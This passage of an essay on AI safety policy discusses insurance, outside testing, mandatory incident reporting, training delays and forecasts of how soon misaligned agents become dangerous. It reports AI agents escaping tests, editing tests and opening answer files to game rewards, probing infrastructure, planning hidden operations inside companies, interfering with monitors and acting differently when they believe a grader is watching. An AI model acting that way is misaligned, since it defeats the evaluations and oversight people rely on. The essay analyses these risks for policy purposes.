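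Insurance would work best for failures that happen often enough to produce a record of claims. Insurers have little experience of AI agents escaping from tests, and one fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. mhdempsey argues in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that safety will survive shareholder pressure only if it affects prices, through certification, service contracts and the treatment of losses nobody will insure. That seems right about what markets need, but someone still has to produce evidence good enough to set those prices.

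### Outside testing and enforced waiting

Companies can produce some of that evidence by inviting investigators, as OpenAI did with METR. METR took no payment for its work and reports that the company was forthcoming. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would work. METR also acknowledges that, when drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A law requiring access after serious incidents would reduce that problem.

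In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan that would require large developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days and let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei's essay of 30 November also proposed evaluators who would work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these ideas but doubts they will be effective, because companies could learn to write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much. He also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their outside evaluators quite the access they promised.

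Amodei also wants a legal limit on how quickly AI can help build its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train future ones. In the window model, if a 75-day wait were added in full to every six-month doubling, the same 3.3 doublings would take about 28 months instead of 20. The minimum would still come at the same level of capability, so the extra eight months would help only if people used them to reduce the harm from wrong goals or to find more of it.

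Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. AI shares had been volatile, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but there is no sign that it alarmed them. Critics such as the congressman Greg Casar want more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he calls for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

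### Estimates of the time left

Published estimates range from six months to decades, partly because they concern different events. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay from August 2026, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra writes that leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. She compares the July incident with reward hacks from six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She thinks another jump of that size could make agents inclined to try such an operation. Her forecast rests on one comparison between two dates. Demand for METR's work also grows when people worry about such incidents, though that doesn't make her wrong.

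Amodei gave a similar figure in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, and thought that slowing down might give alignment work another year or two. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. Amodei sees far more of Anthropic's unreleased work than outside forecasters do, but he was preparing to sell its shares and could gain from rules that bind his rivals.

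The 12 months in mhdempsey's title refer to the influence of employees. He argues that researchers who care about safety can threaten to leave, but that this threat weakens as AI does more of their work and as companies answer to public shareholders. He wrote before Anthropic listed on the stock market, and the company's decision to delay training so soon after listing is weak evidence against his argument. As an investor, he may also be inclined to look for ways to make safety profitable.

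At the other extreme, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argued in 2025 that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people can stay in control of it. Its argument relies on organisations adopting new technology slowly. Slow adoption would give society time to deal with faults in products, but it offers less protection against incidents like the one in July, which did not depend on having customers.

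None of these estimates is based on a measurement of when total harm will begin to rise. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* looked for papers that directly measure how the work of alignment grows with capability and found none. Its own measurements cover a few faults in open models, and it makes no claim about the most capable models. OpenAI charted how often agents probed its infrastructure and contacted each other over one training run, and both rates rose. A proper estimate would need figures like these for several generations of models, weighted by harm and separated by cause. The monitors used to collect them would also have to stay equally good at catching each kind of failure.

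Until someone collects them, several observable changes would suggest that the window is closing:

- Models do better in tests while serious incidents become more common or more harmful in real use.
- Outside investigators keep finding serious misconduct that a company's own monitoring missed.
- Agents interfere with monitoring more often, or direct their deception at people and not only at automatic graders.
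- When researchers give copies of newer models opposite beliefs about the grader, the gap in behaviour keeps growing, as it did for o3.
- Companies keep their best models for internal use for longer, with weaker safeguards than customers get.
- Developers shorten their waiting periods when a competitor releases a better model. An early test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
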